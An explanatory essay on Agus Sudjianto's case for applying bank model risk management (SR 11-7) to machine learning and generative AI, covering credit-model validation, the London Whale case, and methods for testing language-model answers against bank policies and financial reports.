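# Agus Sudjianto's case for applying bank model risk management to AI

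## The bank rules and what Sudjianto claims for them

Model risk management is the system a bank uses to list, test, approve, monitor and challenge the models behind its decisions, such as whom to lend to or how much capital to hold. The reference text for American banks was SR 11-7, supervisory guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which leaves out generative AI and AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps). Agus Sudjianto, a former head of model risk at Wells Fargo, argues that model risk management is a ready template for governing machine learning and generative AI, inside banking and well beyond it. He made the argument with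 the 2011 text in mind and took most of his vocabulary from it.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The OCC's guidance from 2000 concentrated on checking models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) also covered how banks build, use and govern them. It did not prescribe any particular statistical test or pass mark. Each bank had to choose and justify its own tests.

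The agencies defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. The inputs could rest partly or wholly on expert judgment, but the output had to be quantitative. More qualitative methods fell outside the definition, although the agencies told banks in a footnote to keep those under rigorous control too.

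A bank's model for credit card applications might take in an applicant's income, existing debts and repayment history. A formula fitted to past customers uses these to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within two years. A report then passes the estimate to the lending system, which approves anyone below, say, 5%. The agencies count input, processing and reporting as parts of the model, so a model with a sound formula is still faulty if its report is garbled.

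Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The agencies traced it to two sources. One is error, such as a coding slip, a badly chosen sample, or an income field that half the applicants filled in as monthly pay and half as annual. The other is misuse. The card model can be free of errors and still create serious model risk if the bank applies it to small-business loans or keeps using it after customers' behavior has changed. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also counts misunderstanding a model's limitations as misuse.

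Responsibility for the card model starts with the business unit that wants it. The agencies divided the roles into ownership, controls and compliance. Bankers more often speak of a first line, the unit that builds and uses the model, and a second line, the independent risk staff who review it. The consultancy iason (2026) describes the second line as challenging the model through validation. In the first line, the developers write down what the model is for, justify their choice of data, test the model on a range of inputs, including extreme ones, and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to follow.

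The card model also goes into the model inventory, a bank-wide register of models in use, in development or recently retired. Its entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expects the model to stay valid. The register also helps the bank find models that draw on the same data feed or share an assumption. A single fault can affect all of these models at once, and reviewers would miss that risk if they looked at each model separately.

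The second line examines a model more closely when more is at stake. The agencies wanted the most rigorous treatment for models that materially affect business decisions and for those whose failure would hurt the bank's finances most. A model used in every card approval would rank high. A small community bank with a few simple models could do much less.

Validation is the set of checks meant to show that a model works as intended for its stated use and where it fails. It has three parts.

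- Conceptual soundness concerns whether the data, design and assumptions suit the intended use. For the card model, the validators check whether the past customers in the data resemble the people who will now apply, and whether there is a reason to think each variable bears on repayment. They nudge the inputs a little and watch the estimate. A large jump after a small change in income suggests an unstable model. They also compare the design with alternatives.
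- Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. In a back-test, the validators use a period that the developers did not draw on. Say the model gave 1,000 approved customers an average default probability of 3%. About 30 should default, and if defaults are independent of one another, chance alone will keep the count between roughly 19 and 41 in 95 cases out of 100. A count of 55 needs explaining. (In a recession defaults come in clusters, so the honest range is wider.)
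- Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank puts the model to work. Staff track whether applicants, products or the economy have moved away from the conditions the developers assumed, and compare the estimates with outside benchmarks such as credit bureau data. They also record overrides, the cases where a loan officer sets the model's output aside. If officers override it often, or do better when they do, the model probably needs rebuilding.

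The two-year horizon makes the back-test slow, so the agencies told banks to add early-warning measures for such models. For a credit card, these might be payments missed in the first few months. The agencies did not accept these measures as a substitute for the full test. They also wanted a review of every model at least once a year.

At the end of the first round, the validators may clear the model, clear it under tight limits, or reject it. Their verdict gets its force from effective challenge, which the agencies called a guiding principle and described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The people who use a model are poorly placed to challenge it because they seldom object to results that favor them. A credit card team with a growth target, for example, has little reason to complain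 that the model approves too many applicants. A validator with no standing in the bank is not much better placed. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. American Banker's *How Wells Fargo is deploying the White House's AI Bill of Rights* includes an interview describing how Sudjianto's old bank separates the team that develops models from the group that reviews them. Internal audit then checks whether the whole system works, without redoing the validation.

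If the bank had bought the card model from a vendor, it would still have had to validate its own use of the product. Where the vendor kept the code secret, the agencies expected the bank to rely more on varying the inputs, on benchmarks and on its own customers' outcomes. They did not think validation could remove all model risk. Limits on use and deliberately cautious adjustments were meant to address the risk that remained.

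### Sudjianto

Sudjianto spent more than a decade at Ford, where the work included designing V6 and V8 engines, and moved to Bank of America around the start of 2004 knowing nothing about banking, by Sudjianto's own account. After senior posts in quantitative risk there and in analytics at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, Sudjianto became head of model risk at Wells Fargo. In 2024, shortly after retiring from the bank, Sudjianto joined H2O.ai, which sells software for building predictive and generative AI, as a senior vice president in charge of developing its evaluation products, according to the company's announcement, *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy*. H2O.ai has since released software for validating generative AI, and *New Model Validation Capabilities Ensure Transparency, Compliance, and Trust in AI*, which presents the software, includes an endorsement from Sudjianto.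 The company therefore has a commercial interest in Sudjianto's argument that AI should be tested as banks test models.

The most recent listing of Sudjianto's posts is in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) for a May 2026 talk. It still includes the H2O.ai position, and adds a senior advisory role at the consultancy McKinsey and Sudjianto's own venture, MoDeVa.ai, a platform for interpretable machine learning and model testing. Sudjianto is also executive in residence at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, in the Center for Trustworthy AI through Model Risk Management, according to The AI Summit New York's *Agus Sudjianto*. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) lists the university as Sudjianto's only affiliation.

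The center's name nearly summarizes Sudjianto's argument, which took a few years to become that broad. In 2022 it was still about banks. The abstract for a talk planned for that April, Claremont McKenna College's *Responsible AI in Finance* (2022), describes model risk management as the way banks, having learned from past financial crises, make sure they develop and use models responsibly, including AI. By the spring of 2024 he had extended the argument beyond banking. UNC Charlotte's *Developing Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports a seminar on 30 April that called for proactive model risk management of AI. The abstract of a keynote with the same title as the seminar, Loyola University Chicago's *Performance Is Not All You Need*, offers banking's "battle-tested principles" as a guide for machine learning across industries. Generative AI became one of his main subjects when he moved to H2O.ai that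 summer.

### The argument in four premises

Sudjianto gave the fullest informal statement of the case in a podcast interview, GDS Link's *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*. GDS Link, which makes software for lenders, published it on 23 September 2024, according to the podcast listing Chartable's *The Lending Link*. The argument is scattered through the interview, but when put in order and filled in from a paper from the following month, it has four premises.

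The first, as Sudjianto told the interviewer, is that "model is a product, model will fail." This is an engineer's view. An engine has to start in a Minnesota winter and run through a Death Valley summer, so its designers learn little from testing it on a mild day and look for the conditions that break it. Sudjianto wants validators to test models to failure in the same way, to learn how, how badly and why they break. Sudjianto says banks' credit models worked in good times, when banks hardly needed them, and failed in bad ones. When COVID-19 arrived, unemployment rose sharply in a way that had no precedent in the data behind the models.

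The second premise is that the harm depends on the use. A poor background picture for a slide does no harm, and Sudjianto calls such uses of generative models "mindless entertainment". The same technology can do serious harm in a lending or medical decision. Sudjianto also contrasts two predictive models. A video app can retrain its recommender every fifteen minutes, because viewers' tastes shift and a bad suggestion does little harm. A bank that approves a loan may still hold it in the next recession, and the decision can shape the applicant's economic life for years. It follows that the amount of testing should depend on the decision at stake, much more than on whether the system is labelled "AI". This applies SR 11-7's rule of proportion to new technology.

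Sudjianto also claims that banks already have a mature way to find a model's failures before using it. In the interview, he said that American banks had practiced model risk management for twelve years and that the practice was "very, very mature", while other industries, such as medicine, had nothing of the kind. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), written with Aijun Zhang of Wells Fargo, describes the practice. Validators begin with the model's business purpose and ask what could go wrong, including unintended consequences. They choose a way to measure each risk and set a threshold for how much of it the bank will accept. If the risk is that the card model will approve people who cannot repay in a downturn, for example, they might limit how far actual defaults may exceed predicted ones under recession conditions. Sudjianto and Zhang then go through the three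 parts of validation from SR 11-7 (they write "outcome analysis") and give current statistical methods for each. They stress that some of this work should begin while developers are still building the model, subject to independent review later.

The last premise is that the principles do not depend on the type of model. Without it, banks might be excellent at checking credit scorecards and still have nothing to offer a hospital with a chatbot. The paper with Zhang is almost entirely about predictive models, but the two write in the conclusion that its principles also apply to more complex models, including generative AI, "though the detail testing approaches will be different". They leave fairness, safety and security to a separate paper. On this view, a validator can ask the same questions of a chatbot as of a card model, but will need different evidence to answer them. The questions include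 whether the model's design suits its purpose, whether its answers hold up against what is known to be right, and whether it still works six months later. A month after the paper, Sudjianto was presenting the idea as a program in a GARP webcast, *Managing the Risks of GenAI Models* (2024). Its outline places the validation of large language models within frameworks like SR 11-7 and lists conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and continuous monitoring among its topics.

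In the September 2024 interview, Sudjianto concludes from these premises that "the foundation of responsible AI is model risk management", which allows that responsible AI may require more. Sudjianto therefore argued that universities should teach the discipline, so that graduates can take it into fields that lack it, such as health care. Sudjianto also argued that, because testing generative AI is tedious, expensive and specialized work, somebody should build tools that let organizations without a large bank's staff do it. This was Sudjianto's stated reason for joining H2O.ai.

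## Predictive machine learning: understanding the model and testing it to failure

Banks' methods are most developed for predictive models, which learn from past cases to estimate something like an applicant's chance of default. These models are therefore the fairest test of Sudjianto's claim that banks already know how to find a model's failures before using it. Sudjianto and Zhang go through the methods one by one, and many of the tests are included in PiML (Python Interpretable Machine Learning), a free toolbox that Sudjianto built at Wells Fargo with four colleagues. In the GDS Link interview, he said that the team wrote the first version in about five months for a conference workshop, and that people had since downloaded it more than 300,000 times.

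### Models that need no added explanation

Work on conceptual soundness starts with the data. Sudjianto and Zhang have validators look for missing incomes, impossible credit scores and outliers, and decide whether an odd value is a typing error or correctly describes a rich applicant. They favor variables with a plain meaning, such as the ratio of debt to income. They also propose a statistical check for deciding whether to keep a variable. Applicants' location may correlate with default in the raw data, but if the link vanishes among people with the same income and credit history, location is probably not a cause. The check is better at ruling out variables than at proving causes, since a factor the bank never recorded can also make a variable pass.

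The model itself is harder to judge, because it may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and nobody can follow the sum by reading it. One response is to leave this black box as it is and explain its outputs afterwards. A method called LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases close to one applicant. Another, SHAP, divides the applicant's estimate among the inputs according to how much adding each one changes the estimate, averaged over the different orders in which the inputs can be added. Sudjianto dismissed such explainers on the podcast, saying "they are not reliable because they are approximation".

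Sudjianto prefers an inherently interpretable model, one whose own structure shows how inputs produce the output. The main example in the paper with Zhang restricts the model to a sum of separate effects:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₗ(xⱼ, xₗ)

Here g₀ is the overall average, each gⱼ is a curve for one input, and each gⱼₗ is the extra effect of two inputs in combination. Statisticians call this form a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Machine learning finds the shapes of the curves, which can bend to follow the data, but no term combines more than two inputs, so each one can be plotted.

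An invented credit card applicant shows how the model reaches a decision. The model adds up effects in log-odds, then converts the total to a probability. It starts from an average of −3.0, equivalent to a 4.7% chance of default. Two missed payments add 0.9, heavy debt adds 0.5, and a good income subtracts 0.4. The combination of missed payments and heavy debt adds another 0.3. The total is −1.7, or about 15%. If the bank's cutoff is 5%, it refuses the card and can name the missed payments as the largest single reason. American lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and Sudjianto and Zhang cite a 2022 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told them that using an opaque algorithm did not exempt them. Validators can also plot every curve. If one showed risk falling as missed payments rose, they would know that something had gone wrong.

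Sudjianto and Zhang also count some neural networks as interpretable. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. This splits applicants into regions, each with its own linear formula. The formula for a given applicant is exact, so LIME's approximation is unnecessary. But this is less transparent than a sum of curves, because a large network can have a huge number of regions, and a validator can't tell from one applicant's formula what happens to a similar applicant in a neighboring region.

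Added explanations are easier to defend than Sudjianto allowed on the podcast. SHAP's contributions do add up to the gap between the applicant's estimate and a baseline, but they can mislead. Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points of risk only when an applicant has both heavy debt and a new job. Compared with someone who has neither, SHAP gives each factor 5 points, although removing either one would take away all 10. An additive model would show a single joint effect of 10. But a validator who knows how SHAP works can allow for this, and can test an explanation by changing the input it singles out and checking how the estimate changes. A bank that has bought a model with secret code may have no better option. Sudjianto and Zhang are also milder in print, where they write that complex models often require such tools and warn that the results may not explain the model accurately.

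A bank might also accept a black box because it predicts better. Sudjianto and Zhang promise "the best of both worlds" from interpretable machine learning, but they report no accuracy comparison of their own. A model limited to interactions between two conditions at a time could lose some accuracy. Suppose risk rises by 16 points only when three conditions coincide, and all eight combinations of the conditions are equally common. The best-fitting model of this kind will add 14 points for people who meet all three conditions and will be 2 points off for everyone else. That error is modest, and how often credit data contain such effects is an empirical question.

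Under the paper's approach, a bank benchmarks its model against simpler and more complex ones, and accepts extra complexity only if it brings a demonstrable gain. This rule would allow a black box that was clearly better. Sudjianto took a harder line on the podcast, calling interpretability "solved" for tabular data (rows and columns of numbers, as in a loan file) and seeing no excuse left for opaque models there. Sudjianto said interpretability was still a challenge for language and vision models.

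### Looking for the conditions that break the model

A readable model can still be wrong. Sudjianto's engineering background shows most in outcomes analysis. On the podcast, he called validation "model hacking".

Suppose a bank tests a new model on 10,000 past applicants whose repayment it already knows. The model correctly classifies 90% of them as having repaid or defaulted, and makes 1,000 mistakes. The validators then split the results by length of credit history. For the 500 people with short histories, the model is right only 60% of the time and makes 200 mistakes. For the other 9,500, it is right 91.6% of the time and makes 800 mistakes. People with short histories are 5% of the applicants but account for 20% of the mistakes, which the validators could not have seen from the overall accuracy alone.

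The next step is to find out why the model does badly on applicants with short histories. If it also did badly on them in its training data, it is probably too simple for these people or has too little information about them, and a new variable such as rent payments may help. If it did very well on them in training but badly on new cases, it has in effect memorized the few examples it had. In that case, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest penalizing complexity. They also suggest a separate model for the weak segment. In the meantime, the bank could send applicants with short histories to a loan officer.

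A small segment can look weak by chance. In a group of 20, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 75% or worse about four times in a hundred, so validators who search hundreds of small groups will almost certainly find some that look weak. They should check any such finding on fresh data. Testing more segments can't make up for missing repayment outcomes, because a bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Sudjianto and Zhang want validators to look for good customers whom the model wrongly marks as risky, but those are the people most likely to be missing from the records.

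Reliability is how far the bank can trust an individual estimate. About one in ten of the applicants given a 10% chance of default should default, and a calibration plot compares predicted and actual default rates at every level of risk. The Brier score is the average squared gap between estimate and outcome, so an estimate of 10% scores 0.01 if the applicant repays and 0.81 if the applicant defaults. Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend conformal prediction, which puts a range around each estimate. They say the bank may want to lend more conservatively where the estimates are unreliable.

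To test robustness, validators add small random errors to the inputs and run the model again. Say one model scores 90.5% on clean data and another scores 90%. If small errors in the income data lower the first model's score to 85% and the second's only to 89%, the second is the safer choice. The first has probably fitted chance patterns in its training data. Developers can respond by pruning the model's decision trees, averaging several models, or adding noise during training.

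Testing resilience, the ability to cope with changed conditions, is the closest equivalent to testing an engine in Death Valley. Validators compare the model's performance in different periods and simulate extremes such as a recession. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can expose an engine to real cold, while a bank can only simulate a future recession, using assumptions about how borrowers will behave. Sudjianto conceded on the podcast that back-testing covers only the past, while the model has to predict the future. For high-stakes models with very uncertain outcomes, he therefore wants banks to run challenger models alongside the main one, because "different model will be wrong differently". If three models forecast losses of 2%, 3% and 9%, the bank learns that its forecast is very uncertain. If they agree, they may still all be making the same mistake, since they learned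 from the same history. Sudjianto also wants the bank to prepare a playbook so that its staff know what to do when the model fails.

### Watching for drift

Once the model is in use, the bank has to tell apart two kinds of change. Data drift means that the applicants have changed. Concept drift means that similar applicants now behave differently. Sudjianto and Zhang give several formulas for data drift, among them the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the old shares P with the new shares Q:

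KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

In a simple example, 30% of applicants had low incomes, 40% had middle incomes and 30% had high incomes when the developers built the model, and the shares are now 20%, 40% and 40%. The sum is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or 0.035. Swapping the old and new shares gives 0.034. The population stability index (PSI), as banks usually calculate it, is the total of the two, about 0.07 here. By a common rule of thumb in credit scoring, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift.

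Sudjianto and Zhang mistakenly treat the PSI as another name for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that compares each set of shares with the average of the two sets. For the same applicants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.012 (with logarithms to base 2). If the shares moved much further, to 10%, 30% and 60%, the PSI would be 0.46 but the Jensen-Shannon divergence only 0.08, so a bank that applied the usual PSI thresholds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence would get no warning.

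These figures also don't show whether a change is harmful. A shift toward richer applicants can produce the same PSI as a shift toward poorer ones. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore put the thresholds on the variables that most affect the model's predictions. When a variable crosses its threshold, staff review the model before deciding whether to retrain it.

To detect concept drift, the bank needs to know who defaulted. For each new applicant, Sudjianto and Zhang find the most similar people in the development data, then compare the model's errors on the two groups. If the errors are similar, the old link between inputs and default still holds, and any decline in performance probably comes from a new mix of applicants. If they differ, the link has changed. The method works poorly when new applicants have no close counterparts in the old data, which is likely in the kind of crisis that worries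 Sudjianto. It is also slow for a model that predicts default over two years, because the bank must wait for the outcomes.

In the paper, Sudjianto and Zhang list continuous learning as one way to keep a model up to date, but warn that such a model may overfit short-term noise. On the podcast, Sudjianto had called continuous learning "completely the wrong thing" for loan approvals. The two positions are compatible if the paper's advice applies only to uses such as fraud detection, but Sudjianto and Zhang do not limit it to such uses.

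### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase provided an early test of whether banks work this way. In 2012, a year after SR 11-7, it lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The press nicknamed the trader responsible the London Whale. The bank's risk model did not use machine learning, but the same guidance covered it. The model calculated value at risk (VaR), the most a portfolio should lose on 95 days out of 100.

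The bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, laid part of the blame on a spreadsheet error that lowered the VaR, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). A formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values, when the modeler had meant to use their average. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum, so the error halved the apparent movement. Staff had to fill in the spreadsheets by hand, according to a passage from the report's appendix quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that some inputs were out of date and nobody had properly checked the formulas.

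A risk committee nevertheless approved the model, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations. Some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the chief investment office, where the trader worked. A US Senate subcommittee was harsher, finding that the new model cut the calculated risk by half overnight and, in a passage quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, that the model's developer also operated it. Another of the bank's models, in effect a challenger model, had pointed to possible losses of $6.3 billion, which proved right, but a risk manager in the office dismissed it.

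Through the task force, the bank was investigating itself. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, noted that the task force's view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched Dimon's own. The Big Picture's *JPMorgan London Calling* (2013) cited a footnote in which the task force admits that it could not verify all the traders' recollections. The findings about the spreadsheets are better supported than the account of who decided what, because they depend less on memory and the Senate investigators reached a similar view of the model.

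SR 11-7 already called for most of what was missing, including testing before use and independent review. Banks' validation teams also replicate models, as *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) describes, and rebuilding this one would very likely have revealed that it used a sum instead of an average. Back-testing should also have helped. Losses should exceed a correct VaR on about 5 days in 100, but if daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a VaR half the correct size on about 20. This evidence suggests that the methods were sound and the bank failed to apply them. Even a better model might not have prevented the loss, since JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) also criticizes the office's judgment, execution and escalation.

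SR 11-7 also had a weakness, because it relied on effective challenge but left each bank to make sure its reviewers had the standing to provide it. JPMorgan failed to do this in an office where a lower VaR gave traders more room under their risk limits. Outside supervisors did not make up for that failure in time. The OCC called the model's implementation "shocking" only later, and the Federal Reserve's inspector general told the Board to improve its own supervision (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014). A hospital or a software company could copy the statistical tests fairly easily, but it would find the validators' independence harder to reproduce, especially without oversight from a bank examiner.

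One case cannot show how well the practice works across thousands of models. In the abstract from Loyola University Chicago, Sudjianto calls it "battle-tested" and cites more than a decade of use as support. Neither the abstract nor the paper with Zhang compares the number of model failures before and after 2011. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* offers a judgment about what might have happened: properly enforced validation would have allowed banks to reduce the risk from the Gaussian copula, a formula for how defaults move together that they relied on before the 2008 crisis.

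Recent figures do not settle the question either. In the spring of 2025, when new US tariffs shook the markets, American banks' trading losses exceeded their VaR more often than at any time since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. As a result, the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more in capital. Back-testing caught these misses, but the count does not show how many there would have been without SR 11-7. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar models under stricter and looser validation, using failure records that banks mostly keep private.

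## Language models: testing answers that have no single correct form

Validators can compare a credit card model's estimates with what borrowers later did, but they have no such simple comparison for a language model that answers questions about a bank's lending policy. Dozens of differently worded answers may be right, while others may be accurate but incomplete, or correct except for one figure. Sudjianto's claim that validation carries over to generative AI therefore depends on finding another way to assess the answers.

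### Where the bank's methods strain

In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo worked out what SR 11-7 would require for generative AI. In outcomes analysis, validators have to judge several qualities at once. For example, a summary of a customer's complaint should include every key point, invent nothing and read well. The model also picks its words partly at random, so a validator who repeats a question may get a different answer and fail to reproduce an error. People can rate the answers, but rating 1,000 of them on four qualities, at two minutes per rating, would take 133 hours, and the bank might have to start again whenever it changed the model. Text is easier to test than credit in one respect, because a rater can judge an answer right away, while a loan may take two years to go bad.

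Conceptual soundness is harder to assess when the language model comes from an outside developer, who usually shares few details of how it was built. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the training data. SHAP and LIME take a lot of computation to run on such models, and they tend to credit individual words or word fragments when the validator wants to know which facts led to the answer. The bank can still examine what it chose itself, such as the instructions, the settings and any source documents. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want it to try simpler methods, such as summarizing a report by copying out its key sentences, to see whether the generative model justifies its complexity.

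None of this explains why the model should give right answers, so the bank has to rely more on outcomes analysis. SR 11-7 already called for that when a vendor kept its code secret. This was workable for a card model because repayment is a clear outcome. When the output is text, the bank can't see the model's design and the results are also harder to judge.

### Human-Calibrated Automated Testing

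In November 2024, Sudjianto and four co-authors from H2O.ai and Wells Fargo proposed automating most of the marking. Their paper, *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages fetched from a fixed set of documents. Validators can use the documents to establish what the system ought to know and to check its answers.

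Software first sorts the documents' passages into topics. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and groups passages whose embeddings are close together. A lending policy might yield topics such as income checks, debt limits and collateral. The validators sample from every topic, so that a rarely used rule on farm loans gets tested too. A language model then writes questions from the sampled passages. Some can be answered with a single fact, while others require the system to combine several passages or draw an inference.

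Sudjianto and colleagues considered using a second language model to score the answers. They objected that it might share the misconceptions of the model under test, and they doubted that a judge nobody could explain would meet a bank's standards of conceptual soundness. They preferred scores based on embeddings, which they describe as transparent. The arithmetic is transparent, but the embeddings come from neural networks that validators can't explain either.

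The arithmetic rests on cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Four scores compare the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, sentence by sentence:

- Context relevance measures whether the system fetched the right passages. For each sentence of the question, the software finds the most similar retrieved sentence, then averages these best similarities.
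- Groundedness measures whether the passages support the answer. The software does the same for each sentence of the answer. With k answer sentences aᵢ and retrieved sentences cⱼ, the score is (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(aᵢ, cⱼ).
- Completeness measures whether the answer leaves anything out. Here the software starts from each retrieved sentence and looks for its best match in the answer.
- Answer relevance measures whether the answer addresses the question. The software looks for each answer sentence's best match in the question.

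Suppose a loan officer asks the system how much of an applicant's income may go to debt payments and who can approve an exception. The system retrieves three sentences: debt payments may not exceed 40% of gross income, a senior underwriter may approve exceptions, and the bank reviews the policy every March. It answers that debt payments can be at most 40% of gross income and that exceptions need a senior underwriter's approval.

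If the two questions match their best passages at 0.78 and 0.82, context relevance is 0.80. If the two answer sentences match theirs at 0.95 and 0.91, groundedness is 0.93. Completeness also counts the sentence about March. If that sentence's best match is 0.24, completeness is 0.70. This low score is misleading because nobody asked about the review. Sudjianto and colleagues let validators weight each sentence, and setting the March sentence's weight to zero would raise completeness to 0.93. But someone then has to decide which sentences matter for every question.

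They also suggest measuring completeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one set of points into another. But their simplified formula just averages the distances between every passage sentence and every answer sentence, and it fails on an easy case. Suppose a passage has two unrelated sentences at a distance of 1 from each other. An answer that copies both should score 0 and one that copies only the first should score 0.5, but the simplified formula gives both answers 0.5.

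### From scores to verdicts

A groundedness score of 0.93 means little until the validators know how people judge answers with that score. They have people label a sample of answers as grounded or not grounded, then fit a curve that converts each score into the probability that a person would call the answer grounded. A score of 0.93 might convert to a probability of 85%.

In the second stage, validators use conformal prediction to decide when they can act on that probability. They take a separate sample of human-rated answers, say 99, and give each an error score of 1 minus the probability the curve gave the rater's label. If the curve gave "grounded" a probability of 85%, the error score is 0.15 if the rater agreed and 0.85 if the rater disagreed. To be right 90% of the time, the validators multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9 to get 90, and use the 90th smallest error score as the cutoff. A new answer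 from the same mix is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its error score will be at or below the cutoff 90% of the time.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.70. For each new answer, the method keeps every label that would have an error score of 0.70 or less. If an answer is rated 85% likely to be grounded, "grounded" would have an error score of 0.15 and "not grounded" 0.85, so the method keeps only "grounded". At 60%, the error scores would be 0.40 and 0.60, so the method keeps both labels and a person should review the answer. If the cutoff is below 0.50, the method may keep neither label, and a person should review those answers too.

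The 90% is easy to misread because it counts answers that include both labels, which cannot be wrong. If half the answers include both, the other half need to be right only 80% of the time for the total to reach 90%. One in five of the verdicts the bank accepted without review would then be wrong.

The method also assumes that new cases resemble the rated ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. A new lending policy or a new version of the language model can break that assumption. It may not hold even at the start, since a hurried loan officer may not ask the kind of question that a language model writes from a policy document. Sudjianto and colleagues warn that a small or narrow sample of ratings weakens the calibration.

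In the last step, validators look for weak areas by topic and type of question, much as they split card applicants by length of credit history. A system might handle farm loan questions and multi-step questions well, but fail on multi-step questions about farm loans. Validators also test the system with misspelled, misleading and out-of-scope questions.

Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the method with plots but report no experiment comparing it with language-model judges or with human raters working alone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the paper when they call for calibrating automated scores to human judgment, but they don't test the method either. Tarun Joshi co-wrote both papers.

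### One wrong figure

By April 2026, Sudjianto's position had changed. In the paper on AI agents, Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues hold that neither embedding similarity nor a language-model judge is suitable as the primary check where errors have serious consequences.

Similarity scores can barely change when an answer gets a key number wrong. Suppose the system tells the loan officer that debt payments can be at most 45% of gross income, when the policy says 40%. An applicant at 43% would wrongly appear to qualify. But almost every word still matches the policy, so the similarity of that sentence might fall only from 0.95 to 0.93, and the groundedness of the whole answer from 0.93 to 0.92. A stricter cutoff would not solve the problem, because a correct answer in unusual words, such as "two-fifths of pretax pay", might score only 0.80. Calibrating the scores to human ratings would not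 solve it either, because the curves proposed in 2024 keep the scores in the same order. The wrong answer would still get a higher probability than the correct one.

Szpruch and colleagues add that similarity scores tend to blur negation, so "may approve" and "may not approve" can get similar scores. The scores are also the same in both directions, so they can't show that one statement implies another but not the reverse. For example, being a salaried nurse implies having a salary, but having a salary does not imply being a nurse. This last objection applies less to another tool in the 2024 paper, a model trained to detect when one text follows from another. But that model also gives only a probability, and it is not guaranteed to detect a wrong number.

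A capable judge given the policy would probably notice 45 in place of 40. Calculation errors are harder to detect. In a scenario from Szpruch and colleagues, a system counts a company's earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio (earnings relative to debt costs) of 2.82 instead of 1.82. The figure looks plausible and passes the judge's check. Szpruch and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not measure how often judges miss such errors.

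They want the check to fit the claim. A program should recompute ratios, look up exact values in a register the bank has verified, and test limits as inequalities with a stated tolerance. Claims about rules should be checked against a formal version of the policy that can handle "not" and "if". For the loan answer, the program would extract 45%, find 40% in the register and reject the answer. Embedding scores and judges could still provide useful warnings.

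*The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of automated auditing, supports a similar division of labor. It recommends using code to check anything code can verify, and keeping language-model judges for complex questions of meaning. Even on those questions, judges can give consistent verdicts while their reasoning varies. On subjective instructions, the stability of the judges' reasoning ranged from 35% to 83%.

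Sudjianto also helped to build a test with exact answers. *FinStructBench* (Sudjianto and Lau, 2026) stores the facts of a financial report in a knowledge graph, a network that links each item to its values and to related items. Both the questions and the correct answers are generated automatically from the graph. The 454 questions cover five types of report, including stress tests and fair-lending reviews, and ten kinds of task, from recalling a figure to noticing that something is missing. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 58% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 65%. Opus 4.6 did 20 percentage points better on numerical computation and 18 points better on cross-references, but no better on questions that required a complete list or data from several tables.

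Looking up the answers in the graph scored 100%, but only because the questions came from the graph. That score cannot show whether the graph captured the report correctly, and extracting facts from a report is itself hard. When Sudjianto and Lau had Claude Opus 4 extract the data on its own, it recovered only 12.5%. They did better by applying fixed text patterns first and then using the language model, which added 22% more entries from the prose. They also call the remaining failures "scale-resistant", but that is a strong conclusion to draw from two models, neither of which is now among the newest.

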